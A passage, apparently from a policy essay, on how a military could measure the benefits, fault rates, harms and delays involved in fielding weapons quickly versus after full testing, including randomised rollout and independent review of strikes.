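People who argue for speed usually give no values for any of the four quantities, although a military could collect them. To estimate V, it needs casualty figures from similar units with and without the weapon. When there are too few weapons for every unit, it could draw lots to decide which units get them first, so that the weapon doesn't look better than it is because the best-led units received it. The counter-drone memo's records of delays and refusals could help if they include what happened at the base during the wait, but they would mislead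 if nobody kept equally careful records of harm after approval.

We can estimate q from how often late tests found serious faults in past programmes. The Pentagon's test office has judged only a low share of systems survivable, which suggests that q is not small, at least for weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Smaller test staffs could make q look lower because they would find fewer faults.

H depends on how long wrong strikes go unnoticed, so someone outside the unit that fired has to examine a random sample of strikes, including those whose video failed. T is the easiest to measure, because a programme can record how many weeks it spends flying trials, repairing faults and waiting for signatures. If most of the time is spent waiting for signatures, the military can field the munition sooner by shortening that wait, and still run every trial.
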